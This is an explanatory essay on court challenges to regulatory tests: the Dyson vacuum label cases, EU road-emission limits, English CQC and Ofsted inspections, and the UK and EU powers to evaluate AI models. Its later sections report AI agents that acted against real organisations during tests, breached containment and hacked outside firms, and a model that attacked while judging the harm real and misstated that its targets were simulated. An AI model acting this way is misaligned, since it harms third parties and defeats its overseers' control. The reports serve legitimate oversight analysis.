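Cenelec, a European standards body, had already included a test with dust in section 5.9 of its vacuum cleaner standard. The laboratory feeds in dust until the machine signals that it is full, the pressure inside falls by 40%, or the dust reaches 100 grams per litre of capacity. The Commission left this section out of the label test. It later argued that different machines would be filled to different levels, so their results would not be comparable.

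### From defeat to annulment

In October 2013, Dyson asked the General Court of the European Union to annul the regulation on energy labelling. The court rejected the action two years later. It treated the case as a dispute about technical judgment, in which the Commission loses only if it has made a "manifest error". Dyson had not shown that a more reliable, accurate and reproducible test existed, according to the court's *Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (2015). A test is reproducible if different laboratories get the same result from the same machine.

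Dyson appealed to the Court of Justice, the higher court, and won. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber) of 11 May 2017* (2017) found that the General Court had misread Dyson's main argument, which was that the Commission had no power to choose an empty container at all, however good its technical reasons. The General Court had also wrongly said that Dyson relied on a single laboratory test, when Dyson had cited several, and had not explained why it rejected a report from an accredited laboratory.

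EU lawmakers may let the Commission fill in the details of a law, but they must decide its *essential elements* themselves, because those involve political choices. The appeal judges held that informing buyers about energy efficiency during use was an essential element of the directive. The Commission therefore had to test machines "in conditions as close as possible to actual conditions of use", with some dust in the container. It also had to consider whether the results were scientifically valid and accurate. The judges sent the case back because the reproducibility of the Cenelec test was a question of fact.

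In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union annulled the regulation without deciding that question. The court read the appeal ruling as setting two conditions for a lawful test. The container had to hold some dust, and the method had to be scientifically valid. The test used an empty container, so it failed the first condition and the court did not need to consider the second.

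The Commission had argued that only tests with an empty container gave results that laboratories could compare. The court answered that even if no valid test with dust existed, the Commission was not entitled to use an unlawful test and could have proposed an amendment to the directive.

This reasoning depended heavily on the words "during use". If the directive had only told the Commission to label vacuum cleaners for energy consumption, the Commission would probably have had discretion to choose the test, and Dyson would have had to prove a manifest error, which it had failed to do in 2015. A court can more easily rule that a test measures the wrong thing when the legislature has specified what to measure.

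The court annulled the whole regulation because all the information on the label was meant to come from the test with an empty dust receptacle. EEB's *EU court annuls energy labels for vacuum cleaners* (2018) reported that the labels might soon disappear from shops and that experts feared losing significant energy savings. Dyson's challenge removed a misleading label but did not give buyers a better one.

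### The claim for €176.1 million

In February 2019 Dyson sued for the money it said it had lost because of the label. It claimed €176.1 million if the court compared its actual sales with what it would have sold without any label, or €127.1 million if the court compared them with what it would have sold under a label based on a test with dust.

Under *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2021), a company seeking damages from the EU must prove a *sufficiently serious breach* of a rule intended to give rights to individuals, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage. A breach is sufficiently serious if the institution "manifestly and gravely disregarded" the limits on its discretion. In practice, the court asks whether an authority using ordinary care would have made the same mistake. The test is strict partly so that the threat of liability does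 not stop the institutions from acting.

Dyson argued that the Commission had no discretion to test with an empty container, so any breach was serious enough. The court agreed that the Commission had no discretion but said this did not settle how serious the breach was. It then examined whether the Commission had good reason to distrust the Cenelec test, a question close to the one it had avoided in 2018.

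Here the evidence favoured the Commission. A note in the standard said that the test was not meant to represent a specific filling level. An international working group had recorded doubts about the test's reproducibility in 2008 and 2012. A 2019 Cenelec report found that reproducibility got worse as laboratories used more dust. The court also noted that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, could have objected to the regulation but had not. It concluded that a careful authority could have considered the test with dust too risky to use.

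Advocate General Ćapeta, advising the Court of Justice on Dyson's appeal, thought the General Court was wrong. In her view, the Commission could either choose a test with dust or adopt no test at all. It knew from its own expert report that bagged machines lose performance as they fill, so it must have known that the label would mislead buyers. She thought the difficulty of designing a good test could not excuse using one that the directive ruled out. The General Court had also said that the Commission could not wait for a better test because its delegated power lasted five years, but Ćapeta pointed out that the power renewed automatically unless Parliament or the Council revoked it.

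The judges did not adopt her view and dismissed the claim in a final ruling in January 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (2024). They held that breaking a rule that leaves no discretion is not automatically a sufficiently serious breach, and that technical complexity or difficulties in interpreting the rule can excuse the error.

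Ćapeta's view fits better with the 2018 judgment, in which the court told the Commission what to do if no valid test was available. But the judges deciding the damages claim applied a different legal standard, and the same technical doubts that had not prevented the annulment were enough to defeat the claim. The courts never had to decide whether Dyson had lost any sales. The Independent's *Dyson loses appeal in fight for £150m damages over vacuum cleaner labelling* quoted the company as saying that its earlier victory made the result "all the more perverse".

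After *Dyson*, a company harmed by a new kind of EU test will find it hard to get damages, because new tests nearly always involve technical difficulties the agency can cite. The company would probably need evidence that the agency ignored a clear warning or kept using the test after a court had ruled against it. Annulment is easier to get but may come late. The vacuum cleaner label was in shops for more than four years before its annulment took effect in January 2019.

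### Road tests and the three cities

The Commission had the opposite problem with cars, because a repeatable laboratory test had proved easy to cheat. Volkswagen was found in 2015 to have fitted cars with devices that reduced their emissions in the laboratory, according to Courthouse News. The EU added tests on real roads, using portable measuring equipment.

Road tests vary more than laboratory tests, so the Commission allowed a tolerance. According to DieselNet's *EU court rejects "excessively high" RDE NOx limits* (2018), the Commission multiplied the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor". The EU's Euro 6 standard allowed 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory. On the road, a factor of 2.1 raised the limit to 168 milligrams during a transitional period, and a factor of 1.5 set it at 120 after that.

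Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which had restricted traffic to reduce air pollution, challenged the higher limits. They won in December 2018, a month after Dyson, on similar grounds. The court ruled that the Euro 6 limit was an essential element of the parent regulation, which required cars to meet it in real driving, so the Commission could design the road test but not raise the limit (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018).

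The court added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, this one was so large that nobody could tell whether a car met the standard. For example, a car that records 115 milligrams on the road passes under the limit of 120, but the pass does not show whether the car really emits 115 or emits 80 and the equipment read too high.

The court limited the effect of its ruling more than it had in the vacuum cleaner case. It annulled the limits but left the rest of the road test in place. It also kept the limits in force for twelve months after any appeal, to give the EU time to replace them. The court rejected Paris's claim for €1 for damage to its image.

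Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and the cities lost in January 2022 because they had no standing. The cities had to show "direct concern", which requires, among other things, that the regulation directly affect their legal position. The General Court had thought that it did because EU law stopped cities from banning cars that passed the road test. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) explains that the higher court disagreed because the relevant directive governed the sale and registration of cars, so cities could still restrict where people drove them.

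The higher court confirmed that the cities could keep polluting cars out, which was much of what they wanted, but it did not decide whether the tolerances were lawful. Carmakers had little reason to challenge tolerances that helped them, and the people who breathe the exhaust would struggle to show direct concern. A test that is too lenient may therefore be less likely to be reviewed in court than one that is too strict. Dyson also complained that a test was too lenient, in its case towards competitors, but it had to put the label on its own products, which is presumably why nobody disputed its standing.

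### Repeatable or realistic

Regulators want a test that gives the same result every time and reflects how people use the product, but these aims often conflict. Dyson says it tests its vacuum cleaners with dog biscuits and breakfast cereal and throws the machines down the stairs. Its engineers probably learn a lot from this, but two laboratories would struggle to run these tests the same way.

In an invented example, three laboratories measure the yearly electricity use of two vacuum cleaners, in kilowatt-hours. In homes, the cyclonic machine uses less.

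| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Laboratory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagged machine, empty | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Cyclonic machine, empty | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Bagged machine, with dust | 33 | 36 | 39 |
| Cyclonic machine, with dust | 28 | 31 | 34 |

The empty test gives the same results every time, but it always ranks the machines in the wrong order. The test with dust ranks them correctly within each laboratory. But if the bagged machine goes to Laboratory 1 and scores 33, and the cyclonic one goes to Laboratory 3 and scores 34, the bagged machine wrongly ranks ahead. More laboratories or repeated runs would reduce this problem, but repeating the empty test would not correct its ranking.

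The Commission has struggled to develop a realistic vacuum cleaner test. In 2015 it asked for a new standard for testing with a partly filled container, but a review it commissioned concluded in 2019 that the technical uncertainties were still too great. Chambers' *Dyson loses a lengthy legal battle against the European Commission* noted after the 2024 judgment that the Commission had begun work on new labelling rules.

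Like the vacuum cleaner test with an empty receptacle, AI benchmarks usually leave out the conditions of actual use. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to three language models, which identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. Members of the public who used the same models identified them in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted this failure. Newer models may do better, but a score for the model alone would still not measure how well people do when they use it. If a statute required an AI test to reflect actual use, an agency that relied only on such a score could lose in court, as the Commission did in 2018. A trial with real users would be slower and harder to repeat, and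 a developer could challenge it for that reason. If a flawed Commission evaluation under the EU's AI Act reduced a developer's sales, the developer would have to meet the same legal test for damages as Dyson.

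## English care and school inspections, and the UK AI Security Institute

Dyson won its annulment because a directive specified what the energy label had to measure. English inspection laws specify much less about method, so surgeries, hospitals and schools that receive a bad verdict usually challenge the procedure behind it. Their cases are the closest guide to the duties the UK's AI testers owe a developer before publishing criticism of its model.

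### A surgery's disputed facts

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health and social care in England. It rates services from "Outstanding" to "Inadequate", and providers must display the rating on their premises and website. Parliament created no right of appeal against a report, as Mr Justice Mostyn noted in the High Court case *Hexpress Healthcare Limited, R (on the application of) v Care Quality Commission* (2022). A provider can only complain to an ombudsman or ask for judicial review.

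SSP Health ran about 40 GP practices in north-west England. When the CQC sent it a draft report on one of them, Seaforth Village Surgery, SSP disputed several facts. The CQC gave providers ten working days to propose corrections, but the inspector who had led the visit could reject them. After publication, a provider could ask for a review only if the CQC had not followed its own rating process. SSP asked for one anyway, and the CQC refused in June 2015.

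Mrs Justice Andrews ruled on the dispute in August 2016. She saw little point in inviting corrections if nobody could overrule an inspector who unfairly refused to make them. She declared that if the CQC refuses to correct a finding that is "demonstrably wrong or misleading", it must arrange an independent review on request. The reviewer could be another CQC employee.

SSP still lost most of its claim. Garden Court Chambers' *Is judicial review an adequate remedy for flawed assessments by regulators?* (2016) explains that SSP had obscured its good points with weak ones and had never clearly asked for a review of the inspector's refusal. The judge would have quashed that refusal if SSP had challenged it directly. The CQC's *Judge finds rating review process fair, but identifies improvements* (2016) stressed the part of the ruling that favoured the regulator, but the CQC did change how it handles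 corrections.

The ruling covers only hard facts. If a draft says that a surgery kept no record of its fridge temperatures in March, but the surgery has the log and the inspector will not look at it, somebody independent must. If the draft says that the managers were complacent, the surgery can object before publication, but the ruling does not entitle it to a second opinion.

The Court of Appeal narrowed the duty further in 2023, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Consideration of the CQC's factual accuracy process and post-inspection improvements*, written by a barrister who acted for the CQC. Another judge had read the SSP ruling as letting a provider answer the inspector's response before the independent review began. The appeal judges did not require this extra round and confined the SSP ruling to its facts. They asked whether the provider had received "fair notice of the proposed findings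 and a fair opportunity to answer them", which is all that people criticised by a public inquiry are entitled to.

### Six records out of 60,000

Hexpress, the provider in that appeal, prescribes medicines online and had also challenged the evidence against it. The inspectors had picked nine of its 60,000 patient records at random, could read only six, and had concerns about five. They rated Hexpress's safety "Inadequate". Mostyn thought it arguable that six records could not fairly support such a general conclusion, and he let that part of the case go to trial.

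His concern resembles the auditors' complaint about American truck companies scored on three inspections, but he may have given too much weight to the 60,000. A random sample's reliability depends on its size and hardly at all on how many records go unchecked. If only one in ten of Hexpress's records had been faulty, the chance of finding at least five faulty ones among six would have been about 1 in 18,000. Hexpress had a better argument about what counted as a concern. It said the sample contained only one prescribing error, which would be unremarkable if, as it also said, one in ten NHS prescriptions contains an error.

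Judges rarely change the rating itself. In 2024 a care provider, Seabrooke Manor, asked the High Court to replace three "Requires Improvement" ratings with "Good". The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that the judge dismissed the claim because the CQC was entitled to reach its findings on the information it had.

A provider will also struggle to delay publication. Mostyn refused to postpone the CQC's report on Hexpress until the trial. He said Hexpress needed "exceptionally strong grounds" because Parliament had required the CQC to publish. Earlier judges had given a vendetta or fraud as examples of such grounds.

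A court may leave a report in place even when it finds apparent bias. In *Cygnet Health Care Limited v Care Quality Commission* (High Court, 2025), a hospital company challenged seven reports involving an inspector who had been a patient at two of its hospitals and had complained about his care. The CQC had not fully applied its own policy on conflicts of interest. The judge found a real possibility of bias but ordered the CQC to reconsider only one report, because he thought it highly likely that the others would have been much the same. Cygnet's legal costs exceeded £550,000.

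### Durand Academy and the gravest verdicts

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, visited Durand Academy in south London in late 2016. The school had more than 1,000 pupils, and Ofsted had graded it "Good" three years earlier. This time the inspectors found it "Inadequate" and recommended "special measures", the most serious category of failure. Ofsted sent the school a draft report and gave it five working days to comment. The school replied with 31 pages of objections, and the lead inspector wrote a 26-page response.

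Ofsted's complaints policy let schools ask an investigator to reconsider the inspectors' judgments after publication, unless they were in special measures. Those schools, the worst-graded, could complain only about the inspectors' conduct or the inspection process. Ofsted's reason was that senior staff had already checked the verdicts on them thoroughly.

In 2017 the High Court found this unfair and quashed the report. In the judge's view, Ofsted was telling the school that it didn't need a way to challenge the verdict because Ofsted's checks ensured the verdict would always be right. His criticism was reasonable, since one would expect the most severe verdict to carry the strongest right to object.

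In *Ofsted v Durand Academy* (2018), the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court judge, who had looked only at the complaints policy. It said he should have considered the whole process. A school facing special measures could dispute anything in the draft report, including the grade. Inspectors who had not taken part in the visit then reviewed the evidence and the school's comments, and a regional director had to approve the result. Other schools had a fuller complaints process, but Lord Justice Hamblen wrote that "Fairness does not require equivalence", and those schools could normally use it only after parents had read the report.

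The two inspection rulings can be reconciled because SSP had no way to make anyone but the inspector look at its corrections, whereas several people had checked Durand's report before Ofsted finalised it. An agency that arranges an independent check before it publishes will probably satisfy both rulings, even if it does not consider complaints about its judgment afterwards.

Durand had persuaded a judge to block publication while it sued, but the government ended the school's funding agreement before the appeal, and another trust took over the site.

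### The end of one-word grades

Ofsted won in court but later lost its one-word overall grades for political reasons. Ruth Perry, the head of a primary school in Reading, took her own life in January 2023 after an inspection that downgraded her school from "Outstanding" to "Inadequate". The inspectors had graded most aspects of the school "Good" but found failings in leadership and safeguarding, which determined the overall grade. That December a coroner concluded that the inspection had contributed to her death.

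In September 2024 the government abolished the single overall grade for state schools with immediate effect. Schools still received separate grades for areas such as behaviour and leadership until November 2025, when Ofsted introduced report cards. For these, inspectors grade each of several areas on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional" and judge separately whether the school meets safeguarding standards.

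No court had found the old one-word grades unlawful, but they affected jobs, admissions and house prices and gave parents little information about what was wrong. A report card makes it harder for one failing to define a whole school, though newspapers can still add up its grades. Ofsted can also still place a school in special measures, which is the most serious legal consequence of an inspection.

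Congress made a similar reform to truck percentiles, hiding them from the public without ending the scoring. In both cases, the legislature or the government changed how the results were presented after lawsuits had failed to do so.

### An institute without an Act

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a weaker legal basis than either inspectorate. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament created it, and it appears to have no statutory power to demand a model, order changes or block a release. In 2024 the government said it planned to put the institute on a statutory footing.

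Developers therefore give the institute access by agreement. Anthropic let it test Fable 5 before release, for example, and developers sometimes supply versions with safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot get. Without those versions, many of the institute's tests would measure the safeguards along with the model. A developer that thinks a report is unfair can refuse access to its next model, though refusing might damage its reputation more than the report did.

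The institute gives no overall grade like Ofsted's, but it names companies and their models in its reports. In July 2026 it found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests, which it had run 122 times across several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quoted the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

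In October the institute published a longer account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which said that no real-world harm had resulted. The researchers recreated the test with simulated targets. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often assumed its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in other developers' models.

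Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out the same day. It found the misconduct in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and called it "a severe form of dishonesty". It also noted that the institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time, and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

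The December report concerned two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. *Zero Energy* is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. An older OpenAI model never succeeded.

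The institute disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. It also said that the safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. If every model had the same extra access, the error has little effect on the comparison between them. But the error does make the result weaker evidence that the models could break into a similar real network from outside.

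### Could a developer challenge a report?

No court has ruled on a challenge to one of the institute's reports, so the analysis below is based on the inspection cases and a few others.

The institute's lack of statutory powers would probably not prevent a developer from seeking judicial review. The defendant in the Court of Appeal case *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987) was a City body that policed takeovers without statutory powers. The law firm Kingsley Napley cites the case as authority that courts can review such a body if its functions are public. The institute is a stronger candidate for review because it belongs to a government department. Clearcast, a broadcaster-owned company that vets television advertisements, was not subject to review because it is not a public body, according to CMS's *Clearcast not subject to judicial review*, even though advertisers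 can hardly get on air without its approval.

Because the institute has no statute, a developer cannot argue that its tests depart from the statute's wording. Dyson could compare the vacuum cleaner test with the words "during use", and American insurers could compare their ratings with a regulation. It would also be difficult to claim that the institute exceeded its powers, because a government department generally needs no Act to test software by agreement and publish the results.

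Procedural unfairness looks more promising, because the duty to act fairly comes from the common law. The appeal judges in the Hexpress case relied on that duty where the statute set out no further procedure. A developer would have a reasonable claim if the institute published serious criticism without first showing it the findings, and a stronger one if the institute refused to correct a demonstrable error, such as attributing one model's runs to another. An agreement promising the developer a chance to comment would also help, since courts can hold public bodies to clear promises.

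Anthropic would have trouble making this argument about the October report because it published its own analysis the same day, which suggests that it knew what to expect and had time to respond. A court might also expect less of the institute than of Ofsted, because the institute's report does not put anyone into special measures. But Ofsted is required by statute to publish its reports promptly, and the institute has no such duty to justify denying a developer a few days to reply.

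A challenge to the test's design would be harder. OpenAI could argue that the setup error made the December result irrational, but the institute disclosed the error and the test's other limits. A judge would probably leave readers to decide how much the result proves. The case would be much stronger if the institute had known of the error and concealed it. OpenAI also has little reason to sue, because the institute said the result supported the company's own "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

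Bias is a less obvious ground for challenge, and the October report is more exposed to it. The institute was investigating an incident that its own decision to allow internet access had helped to cause, so it had some interest in emphasising the model's faults. That interest is probably not enough by itself to establish bias, particularly as the institute had published its own account of the incident in August and changed its security. A tester's personal conflict of interest would put a report at greater risk. Under CQC policy, inspectors do not inspect providers with which they had a relevant connection in the past five years. A similar rule for AI testing might exclude many of the people best able to do the work, because the field relies on a small number of specialists who move between developers and government.

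A developer seeking an injunction to stop publication would face nearly as strict a standard as Hexpress did, even though no statute requires the institute to publish. In *Regina v Advertising Standards Authority Limited ex parte Direct Line*, a 1997 case about a regulator run by the advertising industry, the judge found "compelling" public policy reasons against such an injunction. After publication, a developer has until late January 2027 at the latest to challenge the October report, and a judge may consider even a claim made by then too late.

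If the developer won, the court could quash the report or declare it unfair, but the press would already have covered the findings, and the judgment would repeat them. A correction from the institute would cost less than a court case and would probably reach more readers. If Parliament does give the institute statutory powers, developers will have more to fear from its results, but they will also be able to hold it to the terms of the statute.

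## The European Commission's power to evaluate AI models

The European Commission can demand access to AI models, fine developers that refuse and order models off the EU market, whereas the UK AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees. The Commission's powers come from the EU's AI Act of 2024 and have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission has written detailed procedures for using them, but these hardly cover the tests themselves.

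The powers cover *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means they could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping with cyberattacks or escaping human control. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these rules. Earlier in 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

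### From an alert to a withdrawal order

Under Article 90, a case can begin when the scientific panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The panel is a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must give reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission does not have to act on an alert and can act without one.

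Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and other information from a developer. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for a misleading answer.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before testing a model, and it needs one of two grounds. It may test to check whether the developer is complying with the AI Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also test to investigate systemic risk. A developer could object if the Office tested for compliance without asking for information first, so the Office may prefer to cite systemic risk.

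After an evaluation, the Commission can use Article 93 to tell a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand risk reduction only if the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, even though withdrawal is much more drastic. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of imposing its own measures.

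Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in an existing EU law on product inspections. The Commission must state its reasons and normally give developers at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear from them afterwards.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on these models, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores an order under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion.

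The EU courts have full power to review a fine and can cancel, reduce or increase it. They do not have this power over an order to withdraw a model from the market. A developer would have to challenge that order through an action for annulment, under the manifest-error standard under which Dyson lost in 2015. A court would therefore examine a fine more closely than a withdrawal order, even though losing a model's European sales could cost a large developer more.

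A developer will probably be unable to challenge the evaluation result by itself, because it is only a preparatory step. The developer would have to wait for an order or fine that relied on it. If the Commission published a bad result and did nothing else, the developer would be in much the same position as the American respirator manufacturers.

### The rules of July 2026

The European Commission adopted detailed rules on evaluations and fines thirteen days before its powers began. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The Commission can demand access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that run it. It can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have.

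The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, which keeps the test questions secret from the developer. But a developer that later disputes the result will have no record of its own and will depend on the testers' logs, much as UnitedHealthcare relied on the recording of its disputed call.

The Commission can recruit outside experts through an open call or a public tender, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with the model's developer or another one over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them. This is probably sensible, since many organisations that are good at testing models get access or work from developers.

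A developer can object to an expert. The Commission may then end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert lacks the required qualities, which will be hard to show. (The clause that allows this refers to the wrong paragraph of the regulation, a slip that is unlikely to matter.)

Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply is limited to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. After receiving the findings, the developer can see every document they mention, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted file, and they may not share it with the developer. This protects other parties' secrets, but it also prevents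 the developer's own engineers, who know the model best, from checking all the evidence.

The right to see the file also excludes internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel. The regulation does not settle whether the testers' logs and scoring notes count as internal. If the Commission withheld the logs and notes and then imposed a fine based on the test, the developer would have a serious argument that it could not defend itself.

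In an emergency, the Commission can block a model from the market before it opens any proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The developer may get no time to respond before the ban, although it is guaranteed three weeks to answer a proposed fine.

### Tests, scores and replication

The regulation does not specify which tests the AI Office will use, how many attempts a model gets or what score indicates a systemic risk. It also does not require the Office to repeat a test or let anyone else repeat it.

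These choices can decide the result. For example, a hypothetical model has a 10% chance of breaking into a simulated company network on each attempt, and the evaluator calls it dangerous if it succeeds at least once. The same model has a 10% chance of being called dangerous with one attempt, 65% with ten, and over 99% with 50. Two honest laboratories that each allowed ten attempts would reach opposite verdicts about 45% of the time. They could mostly avoid this by reporting the share of successful attempts and running enough of them, but the regulation does not require this.

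The Commission has considered replication or something close to it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported on a workshop where evaluators reviewed outside tests of AI models. The Commission told EU lawmakers that the workshop would inform the coming rules. Bertuzzi noted that such reviews could add to companies' worries about confidentiality. The final regulation does not require peer review.

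The scientific panel may fill some of the gaps. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists advising on evaluation methods among the panel's tasks. Members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations in November 2026. Their advice will not bind developers or the AI Office, but it could still help a developer in court. If the Office ignored its own experts' advice on how many attempts a test should allow, it would need a good explanation.

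The Commission has reasons to keep the rules general. AI tests go out of date quickly and have to fit the risk, since a test of hacking ability reveals little about biological weapons. These are good reasons to leave test questions out of a regulation, but weaker reasons to leave out basic standards, such as reporting every attempt and keeping logs that the developer's experts can examine.

### Meta, TikTok and the user count

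A dispute over fees suggests that the Commission may face legal problems if it first reveals a test method in a decision about one developer. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay the Commission an annual supervision fee, which depends on how many people use the platform each month. In March 2023 the Commission adopted a *delegated regulation* on the fees, a general act that the European Parliament and the Council can block. But it described its method for counting users, which relied on data from outside companies, only in an annex to each platform's individual decision that November.

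Meta and TikTok challenged the Commission's decisions on their fees, and the General Court annulled the decisions on 10 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), it did so because the counting method was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee and the Commission should therefore have put it in a delegated act.

Meta and TikTok still had to pay the fee. The court found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay and kept the decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. Brussels Signal reported in *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) that the Commission treated the ruling as requiring only a formal correction, while TikTok welcomed it and said it would follow the new delegated act closely. Tar and Newman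 pointed out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (2025) that the judges did not decide whether using other companies' data to count users was fair.

The parties had two months and ten days to appeal on points of law. If none did, the judgments became final in about late November 2025, and the Commission's 12 months ran out in about late November 2026.

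Suppose the AI Office gives a developer's model 200 hacking tasks and decides that solving half of them indicates a systemic risk. The developer first learns of the tasks and the threshold from the annex to an order restricting its model. The Office then applies the same annex to a second developer. Both developers could argue that the test is a general method, like the user count, and that the Commission should have adopted it in a general act.

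The AI Act gives them some support. Article 92 requires the Commission to set out the "detailed arrangements and the conditions" for evaluations in an implementing act, which in this case is a general regulation. A developer could argue that a pass mark is plainly one of those conditions. The Act also provides for delegated acts to update the benchmarks that help determine which models carry systemic risk. If the Commission instead created such a benchmark in a decision about one model, the case would resemble the fee rulings even more closely.

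The Commission would reply that the fee followed mechanically from the user count, whereas a finding of systemic risk depends on many kinds of evidence. It could add that a test has to suit the model. These arguments would probably succeed for a one-off investigation in which experts examined a model for several weeks and explained their conclusions, but they would be less persuasive for a fixed pass mark that the Office used repeatedly. The rulings therefore give the Commission a reason either to publish its pass marks in a general act or to avoid using them, which would make its decisions harder for developers to predict.

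A developer that won on this ground might gain little, because the court could keep the restriction in force while the Commission corrected its procedure, as it did with the fees. The court would have more reason to do so if the model was dangerous.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, but it has used its power to demand information. In late August 2026 it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the requests also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

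OpenAI and Anthropic received separate requests after their AI agents left test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient.

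The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment. It also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. If the answers are inadequate, the Office will have met the condition for testing the companies' models for compliance.

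On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the report and quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately commented to Bloomberg. Google disclosed a similar incident in September, but the reported plan does not include it.

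Opening formal proceedings would start the procedure that can end in a fine. It would not mean that the companies had broken the law, and they probably could not challenge that step in court. The Commission can test models and demand information without opening proceedings.

The timing could make it difficult for the Commission to impose a fine. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, and the Commission could not fine anyone under Article 101 until 2 August. The developers' duties had applied for a year by then, but EU law does not allow retroactive penalties. The Commission may therefore have to identify a failure that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that a company did not correct.

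### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers the two incidents. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. A separate exemption covers models that exist only for scientific research. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that both incidents happened during testing and so fall outside the Act.

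The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support, because it requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would add little if the duty began only on release. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that Virkkunen has also said the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

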